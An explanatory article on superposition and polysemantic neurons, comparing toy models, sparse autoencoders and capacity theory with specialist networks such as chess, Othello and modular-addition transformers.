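# Superposition and polysemantic neurons in small game-playing and specialist networks

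## What superposition is and why specialist networks might have less of it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. The list at any point is called an activation vector, and its length is the network's width there. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is one of these numbers, read after the nonlinear function.

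A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this square is empty" or "this text is in French". Many features appear to correspond to directions, which are fixed patterns across the activation vector. The more strongly a feature is present, the more of its pattern the vector contains. Often these directions don't line up with individual neurons, so researchers can't study the network one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

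The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data and asked why some models and tasks have many clean neurons while others have hardly any. Much of the later work concerns language models, which have to handle nearly everything people write about. A network that only plays Othello or evaluates chess positions has a far narrower task, so one might expect its neurons to be cleaner.

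### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which three features share two dimensions. Their directions are vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength t. Reading the features back means taking the dot product of the activation vector with each direction, which gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, leaving t, 0 and 0, the features' original strengths.

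The scheme fails when features occur together. If two are present at strength t, each reads back as t/2. If all three are present at strength t, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no features are present. This error is called interference, and superposition is useful only when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), so that they rarely occur together.

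Suppose a network represents three features, "a knight is pinned", "the a-file is open" and "Black can still castle", as arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 45, 165 and 285 degrees. One neuron applies a ReLU to the horizontal coordinate, and another applies a ReLU to the vertical coordinate. The first neuron's value is 0.71 for the pinned knight, 0 for the open file and 0.26 for castling. The second neuron's values are 0.71, 0.26 and 0. Each neuron therefore responds to two unrelated features. Rotating the three arrows together can make each neuron respond to only one feature, but then neither neuron responds to the third.

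### Polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is not enough to show that a network uses superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains why by distinguishing three terms. Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, and examining that neuron alone can show it. A distributed representation is a property of a feature, whose direction involves several neurons instead of one. Superposition is a property of the whole activation vector, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than there are dimensions.

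A network with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no extra features. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and each feature involves both neurons. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Superposition can also occur without distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. These neurons represent 200 features, each on a single neuron, and the rest of the network can use context to tell which of a neuron's two features is present.

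Rotation is only one way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights can still place several features on the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity during training can keep them there.

The training objective can have a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, making it polysemantic, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, even though the neuron's output doesn't distinguish between those two features.

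*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so the neurons respond to sums and differences. Someone who expected an "x neuron" and a "y neuron" would call them polysemantic, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is compressed. According to the essay, superposition probably still causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, and the essay does not demonstrate other causes in a real model. The example does show that a neuron can look polysemantic because the observer has the wrong list of features, which is an easy mistake to make in a narrow technical task.

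Superposition also takes different forms in different parts of a network. Many of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind modern language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. The neurons are in a separate part of each layer, called the MLP layer. No nonlinear function acts on the individual entries of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them, and an entry that responds to several features is unremarkable. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish superposition in the residual stream, where the network stores features it has already computed, from superposition among neurons, where it computes more features than it has neurons. Researchers understand the second much less well because the nonlinear functions add their own interference.

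### Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests for a feature the researcher has named in advance. The researcher labels many inputs ("this square is empty" or "this square is occupied"), records the activations, and fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum predicts the label. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a neuron's or direction's contribution to see what goes wrong. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to a few neurons at a time, which reveals whether a feature sits on one neuron or several. A feature like "living female footballer" might need three neurons because it is in superposition, or because the network has a dedicated neuron for each of "living", "female"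 and "plays football". A poor score does not prove that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues show that when two sparse features share one dimension in opposite directions, the best linear reading captures only half of each feature's variance, while a reading with a ReLU captures nearly all of it. Probes also cannot give a full count of a network's features, because they find only those someone thought to look for.

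A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without using labels. It approximates each activation vector as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant offset, each d is a learned direction and each f is how active that direction is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most of the f values are zero for any one input. The set of directions, called a dictionary, can be much larger than the number of neurons, which makes the method suitable for studying superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and found many directions that were easier to interpret than the neurons. This is good evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for that layer, but weaker evidence about how many features the layer holds, since the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. Good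 reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues discuss, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while a third type recovered 99.9% of them.

Transcoders apply the same idea to computation. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse dictionary model to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer. A transcoder therefore gives evidence about whether a few neurons are computing what would otherwise take many sparse units. It also makes connections between layers easier to trace, because the direct effect of one unit on a later one is the first unit's activity multiplied by a fixed number that depends only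 on the weights. That number describes the original network only as far as the transcoder is accurate. As with an SAE, the researcher chooses the number of units, so a large transcoder is not in itself a sign of superposition.

### The case for cleaner specialists and the case against

Specialist networks might have less superposition because they have fewer features to represent. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* argues that when a layer has more neurons than features, training pushes strongly towards one feature per neuron, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and features that share a neuron interfere with each other. A language model never has more neurons than features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). In chess, each of the 64 squares is empty or holds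 one of 12 kinds of piece, so 832 yes-or-no facts describe where everything stands. A layer with a few thousand neurons could represent each of these facts with its own neuron.

There is a little direct evidence that specialist networks need less superposition. Yıldırım (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, trained SAEs on a transformer that forecasts time series. Large parts of the dictionaries stayed inactive, and widening them changed forecasting performance by 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concluded that the model did not need superposition to be competitive. However, the study covers one model and one place within it. Inactive entries can also result from a fault in SAE training, since up to 90% of the entries in a large dictionary can go dead unless the training procedure prevents it.

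There are two reasons to doubt that specialist networks have less superposition. First, they are often small, because a narrow task needs less capacity, so the number of dimensions can shrink along with the number of features. Second, a narrow task may not have few features. The 832 facts about a chessboard can form about 340,000 possible pairs, and many of these matter to a strong player, such as a bishop aimed at a particular pawn. A network benefits from representing any combination that improves its output. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model may have one feature for words in capitals, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A specialist network might therefore use its spare dimensions to represent distinctions that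 a general model does not.

Kendiukhov (2026), also summarised by Shi and colleagues, extracted 82,525 dictionary entries from Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data, and found that 99.8% of them did not show up among the main axes of variation in the activations. Kendiukhov reads this as a sign of superposition. The inference is shaky because features at right angles to each other need not line up with those axes either, and the number of entries depends on the size of the dictionaries.

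### How many features, and how many per dimension

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of features in a specialist network with the number per dimension, which is what matters for superposition. For example, a general model with 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions and a specialist with 2,000 features in 200 dimensions would both have ten features per dimension, even though the specialist has a fiftieth as many features. If the specialist had 4,000 dimensions instead, each feature could have its own dimension, with half the dimensions left over. Knowing that a specialist has fewer features is therefore not enough to tell whether its neurons each represent a single feature.

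The number of features depends on what counts as a feature, for example on whether "French" and "French noun" are one feature or two. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing firmly to any. The features in the environment also differ from those the network represents. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of an environment with 10 million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only 10 of them. The richness of a task alone does not determine whether a network has superposition.

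For the second question, Shi and colleagues propose a measure called the packing degree. It is the largest number of features with overlapping directions that a single decoder can read back to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. The three arrows in the plane score 3/2 when the features are sparse enough. A score above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than dimensions. The score depends on the list of features, the accuracy required and the kind of decoder allowed, so two networks' scores can be compared only if all three match. Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks they surveyed, whether general or specialist. Researchers have less direct evidence for specialists, namely descriptions of individual neurons, probe scores, dictionaries and the effects of ablation.

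## Toy networks that compress known features

Superposition is hard to measure in a trained chess or language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating synthetic data, so they knew every feature, how often it occurred and how much it mattered. Their networks are tiny, but they show when compression is worthwhile and provide a basis for predicting the effect of narrower data.

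### Storing features in a bottleneck

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network, which Elhage and colleagues call the ReLU output model, compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, then rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b is a bias, a learned constant for each output. Because both steps use the same weights (the weights are "tied"), the network writes and reads feature i along the same direction, column i of W. The network represents the feature if that column's length is near 1 and ignores it if the length is near 0.

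Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)². The researchers choose each importance weight Iᵢ to represent how much that feature would help with a real task.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased, and the most important were the last. Without the ReLU, the network did not represent more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

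When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the errors from negative overlaps, as with the three arrows in a plane. A negative bias can do the same for slightly positive overlaps, but it also shrinks the features' true values. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign cause errors that cancel out any benefit from an extra feature.

### When two features should share one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues gave the first feature an importance of 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features occurred, from always to 1% of the time. Their phase diagram maps these conditions into three regions, where the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries are sharp, so a small change in frequency or importance can switch the best solution.

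Without a bias, the boundary is easy to calculate. Let each of the two features be present independently with probability p, and let the second have importance I ≤ 1.

If the network stores only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), it reproduces that feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the second feature is present with probability p, so the loss is Ip/3.

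If the network stores both features in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]), the hidden value is x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are correct unless both features are present. If both are present, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller one is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose average square is 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

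Sharing gives a lower loss than storing only the first feature when p²(1 + I)/6 is less than Ip/3, which simplifies to p < 2I/(1 + I). For I = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.18. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0018 with sharing and 0.0033 with only the first feature stored. At p = 0.5, sharing raises the loss from 0.0167 to 0.0458, so the network does better to ignore the second feature.

The threshold depends on the data. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with features that are either on or off. If the features are equally important, sharing is better only when p is below 1/2, whereas the formula above gives a threshold of 1. The threshold is lower because two on/off features cancel completely when they occur together, while features of varying strength usually leave part of the stronger one.

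The p² in the loss from sharing is the chance that both features are present. If the features are not independent, sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than ignoring the second feature when the first is present in less than a fraction 2I/(1 + I) of the inputs that contain the second. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare the second feature is, because rarity reduces the loss from ignoring it and the loss from interference by the same factor. A white knight and a black rook can never stand on the same square, so the features for those two pieces on a given square can share a dimension without interference.

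*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes a similar comparison for any number of dimensions. If every dimension already has its own feature, the network can add another one opposite an existing feature. For independent features that are each active with probability p, this lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p, while interference raises it by an amount proportional to p². A network with more rare features than dimensions can therefore always do better with some superposition than with none.

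Common features can produce a different kind of mixing. Shi and colleagues describe Tom McGrath's exact solution of the bias-free case, in which both weights can settle near 1/√2. The network then outputs the two features' average in place of each. With equal importances, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for opposite directions, so averaging gives a lower loss once p exceeds 4/7. The dimension responds to both features, but the network's output doesn't distinguish them, so averaging doesn't store extra features.

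### Geometry and correlated features

Elhage and colleagues next compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network stored exactly two features per dimension, pointing in opposite directions. At other sparsities, the features formed triangles (three features in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three) and pentagons (five in two). Different shapes occupied separate sets of dimensions at right angles, which limited how many features could interfere at once. Elhage and colleagues suspect this neatness is partly specific to their model.

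The experiments with correlated features are more relevant to specialist networks. When features always occurred together, training placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

One of these experiments used two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features in each set always occurred together. The network stored the features within each set almost at right angles to each other, so nearly all the overlap was between the sets. A general model might likewise store its chess features almost at right angles to each other while they share dimensions with cooking features. A researcher who tested it only on chess would see little superposition, even though the model as a whole had plenty. A new network of the same width trained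 on only one of the sets would have a dimension available for each of its ten features.

### Adding hidden neurons

The hidden vector in these networks has no nonlinear function of its own, so it resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At frequencies between 20% and 50%, three neurons were monosemantic and the other two jointly represented three more features. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features.

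This design is flawed because the network doesn't need the hidden ReLU and will bypass it where possible. The next version gave the neurons a function to compute, the absolute value of each feature. Features were now either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features this way.

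All the neurons remained monosemantic when features were present 30% of the time. A few became slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. At frequencies in between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and the monosemantic ones tended to represent the most important features. These networks used shared neurons to compute as well as to store features.

Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, so researchers who label neurons only by their top examples would wrongly conclude that these neurons were monosemantic.

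Some neurons represented two features with unequal weights. In one pattern, a neuron had input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2, so the first feature leaked into the second's output at four times its strength, while the second leaked into the first's at a quarter. Another neuron suppressed the second output whenever the larger error would have occurred. Neither neuron would make much sense if studied alone.

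### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to every other has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each in a triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

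The best allocation depends on each feature's marginal benefit, which is how much the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. If two features share capacity and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving some capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with partial capacity therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature whose marginal benefit is above this level even at full capacity gets its own dimension, and one whose marginal benefit is below it even at zero capacity gets nothing. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each increase in capacity reduces the loss more than the last, the best solution gives every feature either a full dimension or none.

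Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when features share dimensions in a network whose neurons square their inputs. This depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. For a feature with a mean of zero, k is the mean of its fourth power divided by the square of its mean square. Features share dimensions only if k exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution, and their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cutoff that rises as capacity becomes scarcer. Features above this range each get their own dimension, and features below it get none.

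For the features in the absolute-value experiment, the formula gives a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so features could begin sharing neurons once p falls below 0.6. In the actual ReLU networks, however, the neurons were still monosemantic at p = 0.3. The general rule about marginal benefits, but not this threshold, applies to other networks.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

Random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when a network has more than enough neurons for its features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* They found that pressure towards sparse activity and random noise in the neurons' activity can each lead to it.

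Such collisions could be common in a wide specialist network. Suppose each of the 832 facts about which piece stands where in chess started on a random neuron in a layer of 4,000. On average, about 86 pairs of facts would share a neuron, even though more than 3,000 neurons would be free. Whether a collision lasts should depend on the data. If the two features often occur together, they interfere, and separating them would lower the training loss. If they never occur together, the collision is harmless and may well remain.

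Retraining the network from different random weights could help distinguish these collisions from superposition. Chance pairings should change from run to run, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features are superposed together.

### What newer theory adds

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) showed that superposition depends on the training method as well as the data, which the early work had treated as the main cause. They kept the data fixed and varied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the less frequent ones. With negative weight decay, which pushed each feature's direction towards length 1, it represented nearly all the features, with overlaps.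 Two specialist networks of the same width could therefore have different amounts of superposition even if they had trained on the same games.

Liu and colleagues also linked superposition to the lower loss of larger models. When superposition is weak, the loss comes from the features the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. When superposition is strong, the loss comes mainly from overlaps. The average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depended on width fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

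This evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examined only the weights that produce the model's output. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and usually only a few thousand dimensions, so superposition is unavoidable in those weights. An Othello player chooses among 60 squares, so a network with a few hundred dimensions can represent every possible move without superposition. This comparison doesn't establish whether the network's hidden layers need superposition.

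Guo and colleagues studied how wide a network must be to represent every feature. In a toy network with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were present at once on average, a narrow network ignored many features completely. As the width grew, the number of represented features rose smoothly until all of them were represented. The width at which this happens grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once and n is the total number. E matters much more than n, which appears only inside the logarithm. Superposition occurred both below and above this width, and the number of represented features per dimension peaked near it.

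Recovering features accurately is harder than representing them. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved how many on/off features can be present before the toy network's decoder starts to misread them. With suitable directions and a random selection of features, the average number present can be of order m/ln n. If the decoder must also handle the worst possible selection, the limit falls to about the square root of m. In chess, exactly 64 of the 832 facts are true in every position. Under the worst-case limit, reading them all correctly from overlapping directions would take a width in the thousands, whereas giving each fact its own dimension would take only 832. Superposition may therefore save no dimensions when the list of features is short and many are present at once.

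Real features also differ in how common they are, and the theory here is less settled. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) compressed five features with unequal frequencies into two dimensions and never found a network that represented all five. Guo and colleagues also found that unequal frequencies raise the width needed to represent every feature, because the rarest features enter last. The two disagree about which features are left out when all are equally important, since Jain's networks left out the most common ones. This may be because every feature in Guo and colleagues' larger experiment was rare, whereas a feature present in most inputs interferes with almost anything that shares its dimension.

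### What narrower data should do

Suppose someone trains two networks of the same width in the same way, one on broad data and the other on a narrow part of it. The theory predicts three changes, some with opposing effects.

Narrowing the training data reduces the number of features a network has to represent; a chess network, for example, doesn't need features for French grammar. This should eventually reduce how much features share dimensions, but perhaps not at first. Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features represented per dimension hardly depended on the total number of features, as long as that total was much larger than the number of dimensions. If a network was already leaving some features out, it can represent those in place of the ones removed. Once it represents every remaining feature, removing more reduces sharing directly, and when there are no more features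 than dimensions, sharing is no longer necessary.

The remaining features also become more common. A pinned knight is extremely rare in general text but common in chess positions. More features are then present at once, which increases interference and favours separate dimensions. In the two-feature example, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 was enough to end sharing. Having more features present at once can also make a smaller set harder to fit. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 present at once, E ln(n/E) is about 265. Cutting n to 2,000 lowers it to 184, but if E also doubles to 100, it rises to 300. The specialist network could therefore ignore some features even though it has a fifth as many to represent.

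The third change works against the other two. Removing features frees capacity for finer distinctions, such as combinations of pieces, which are often rare. If two pieces are each on a particular square 10% of the time, independently of each other, both are in place only 1% of the time. Narrow data can therefore replace one set of sparse features with a more detailed set that is also sparse.

The capacity formula from Scherlis and colleagues shows how these effects combine. The rows below apply it to a network that has two dimensions and receives both "major" features, of importance 1, and "minor" features, of importance 0.1. In the first three rows, each feature is present 10% of the time and has a kurtosis of 18. In the last row, each is present 70% of the time and has a kurtosis of about 2.6.

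| Features in the data | Best use of the two dimensions | Features represented per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 4 major, 4 minor | The major features get half a dimension each; the minor ones get nothing | 2 |
| 2 major, 4 minor | The major features get a dimension each; the minor ones get nothing | 1 |
| 1 major, 4 minor | The major feature gets one dimension; the minor ones get a quarter of the other each | 2.5 |
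| 1 major, 4 minor, all common | The major feature and one minor feature get a dimension each; three get nothing | 1 |

In this example, narrowing the data from eight features to six ends the sharing, but narrowing it further to five brings sharing back among features that the broader network ignored. The number of features represented per dimension therefore falls and then rises. Making the previously ignored features common ends the sharing again.

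The remaining features in narrow data may also often occur together, as they would if they all described the same chess position. Training should then push their directions towards right angles. Features that exclude each other, like the 13 possible contents of a square, can share dimensions with little interference.

The result should depend on how many useful fine distinctions a task contains. Modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) may have few, while chess has far more. Networks trained on modular addition are also simple enough that researchers can estimate an effective number of features. Researchers can test these predictions by narrowing the training data, provided they also track how often the remaining features occur together.

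## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113 and worked out how its weights produce the answer. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each possible remainder. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP layer has 512 neurons.

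The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It first memorised the training pairs, and began answering new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using the identities

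cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights then score each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This last step is linear, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 equals 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give cosine −0.22 and sine 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The candidate answers score as follows.

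| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, but with a lead of only 0.38. The second frequency raises the lead to 1.60.

A larger modulus makes the extra frequencies more important. With a modulus of 113, frequency 14 gives the right answer a score of 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4. Removing any of the five from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything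 else lowered it by 70%.

### Ten directions among 512 neurons

Each frequency needs one direction for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies need ten directions. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten account for almost all of the map from the neurons to the output. Keeping only the neurons' activity along these directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised it to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. The network therefore computes its answers using ten features in a layer of 512 neurons, and does not need superposition.

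The number of frequencies varies between networks trained on the same task. Four other training runs with the same architecture used three or four frequencies, and networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) used five to nine. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, a 2025 paper on networks that read the numbers one at a time, reports six to eight frequencies. The rank of the weight matrices, meaning the number of independent directions they use, was always twice the number of frequencies, which supports counting two directions per frequency.

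McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of architectures in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency. For a modulus of 113, that would be 56 frequencies, or 112 directions, which would still fit at right angles in a residual stream of 128 dimensions.

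These features are also poorly suited to sharing dimensions because they are dense. The cosine of the sum's angle is far from zero on most inputs, and all the frequencies are active together. The cosine's kurtosis is 1.5, whereas in the networks that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, features share dimensions only when their kurtosis is above 3.

### Whether a single-frequency neuron is monosemantic

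Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activity using only sines and cosines of the two inputs at a single frequency, and products of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing the activity of all 433 with these approximations raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. The test doesn't show whether the other 79 neurons mix several frequencies.

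A researcher who didn't know about the circle could easily call the 433 neurons polysemantic. At frequency 35, adding 42 to a number moves it around the circle by 13 full turns and 1/113 of another. A neuron that responds most strongly when the sum is 0 would therefore respond almost as strongly to sums of 42, 84 and 13, which are neighbours on the circle even though they seem unrelated. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, and proved that a first-layer neuron with this wave-like form is active only on an approximate coset. The pattern is easier to see when the frequency divides the modulus. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, a neuron can respond to exactly the numbers that leave a remainder of 5, 0 or 1 when divided by 6.

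The neuron is monosemantic if the sum's angle at this frequency counts as one feature, but it usually responds to two features if the angle's cosine and sine are counted separately. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives evidence that the cosine and sine can't easily be divided between neurons. When a sparse dictionary model was pushed to assign each neuron mostly to one dictionary feature, its reconstruction error rose sharply once the main feature's share passed 60%. The angle is better treated as one feature that takes up two dimensions. Responding to both the cosine and the sine isn't superposition, because their directions can be at right angles.

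Two dimensions per frequency doesn't explain why the network devotes so many neurons to each one, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a reason in a variant of the transformer that gives both inputs equal attention. Its neurons also fall into groups by frequency, and each group's phases (the angles at which its neurons respond most) are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The exact score for a candidate answer can be written as an integral over all phases:

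∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of this integral, so more neurons make the approximation more accurate. The spare width goes towards computing a few features precisely, which is almost the reverse of superposition.

Training helps to produce this tidy arrangement. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights affect which one comes to dominate. Weight decay then removes what is left of the others. The result is less tidy in some architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used a modulus of 97 and one training run per architecture, found that the five strongest frequency components held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embeddings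 but only about 75% in those of two simpler networks.

### Counting effective features

Counting features was possible here because researchers had worked out the algorithm. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure for networks whose features are unknown. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each dictionary entry's activity over many inputs. Entry i's share of the total activity is pᵢ. The effective number of features, F, and the number per dimension, ψ, are

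F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) and ψ = F/N,

where N is the layer's width. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active entries give F = 4, but if one has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, F is only about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret a ψ above 1 as superposition.

They checked the measure on 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each compressing 20 features into five dimensions at a different sparsity. The values of ψ calculated from SAE activity correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights. This high correlation means the measure can rank these networks by superposition, but it doesn't guarantee that the absolute counts are right.

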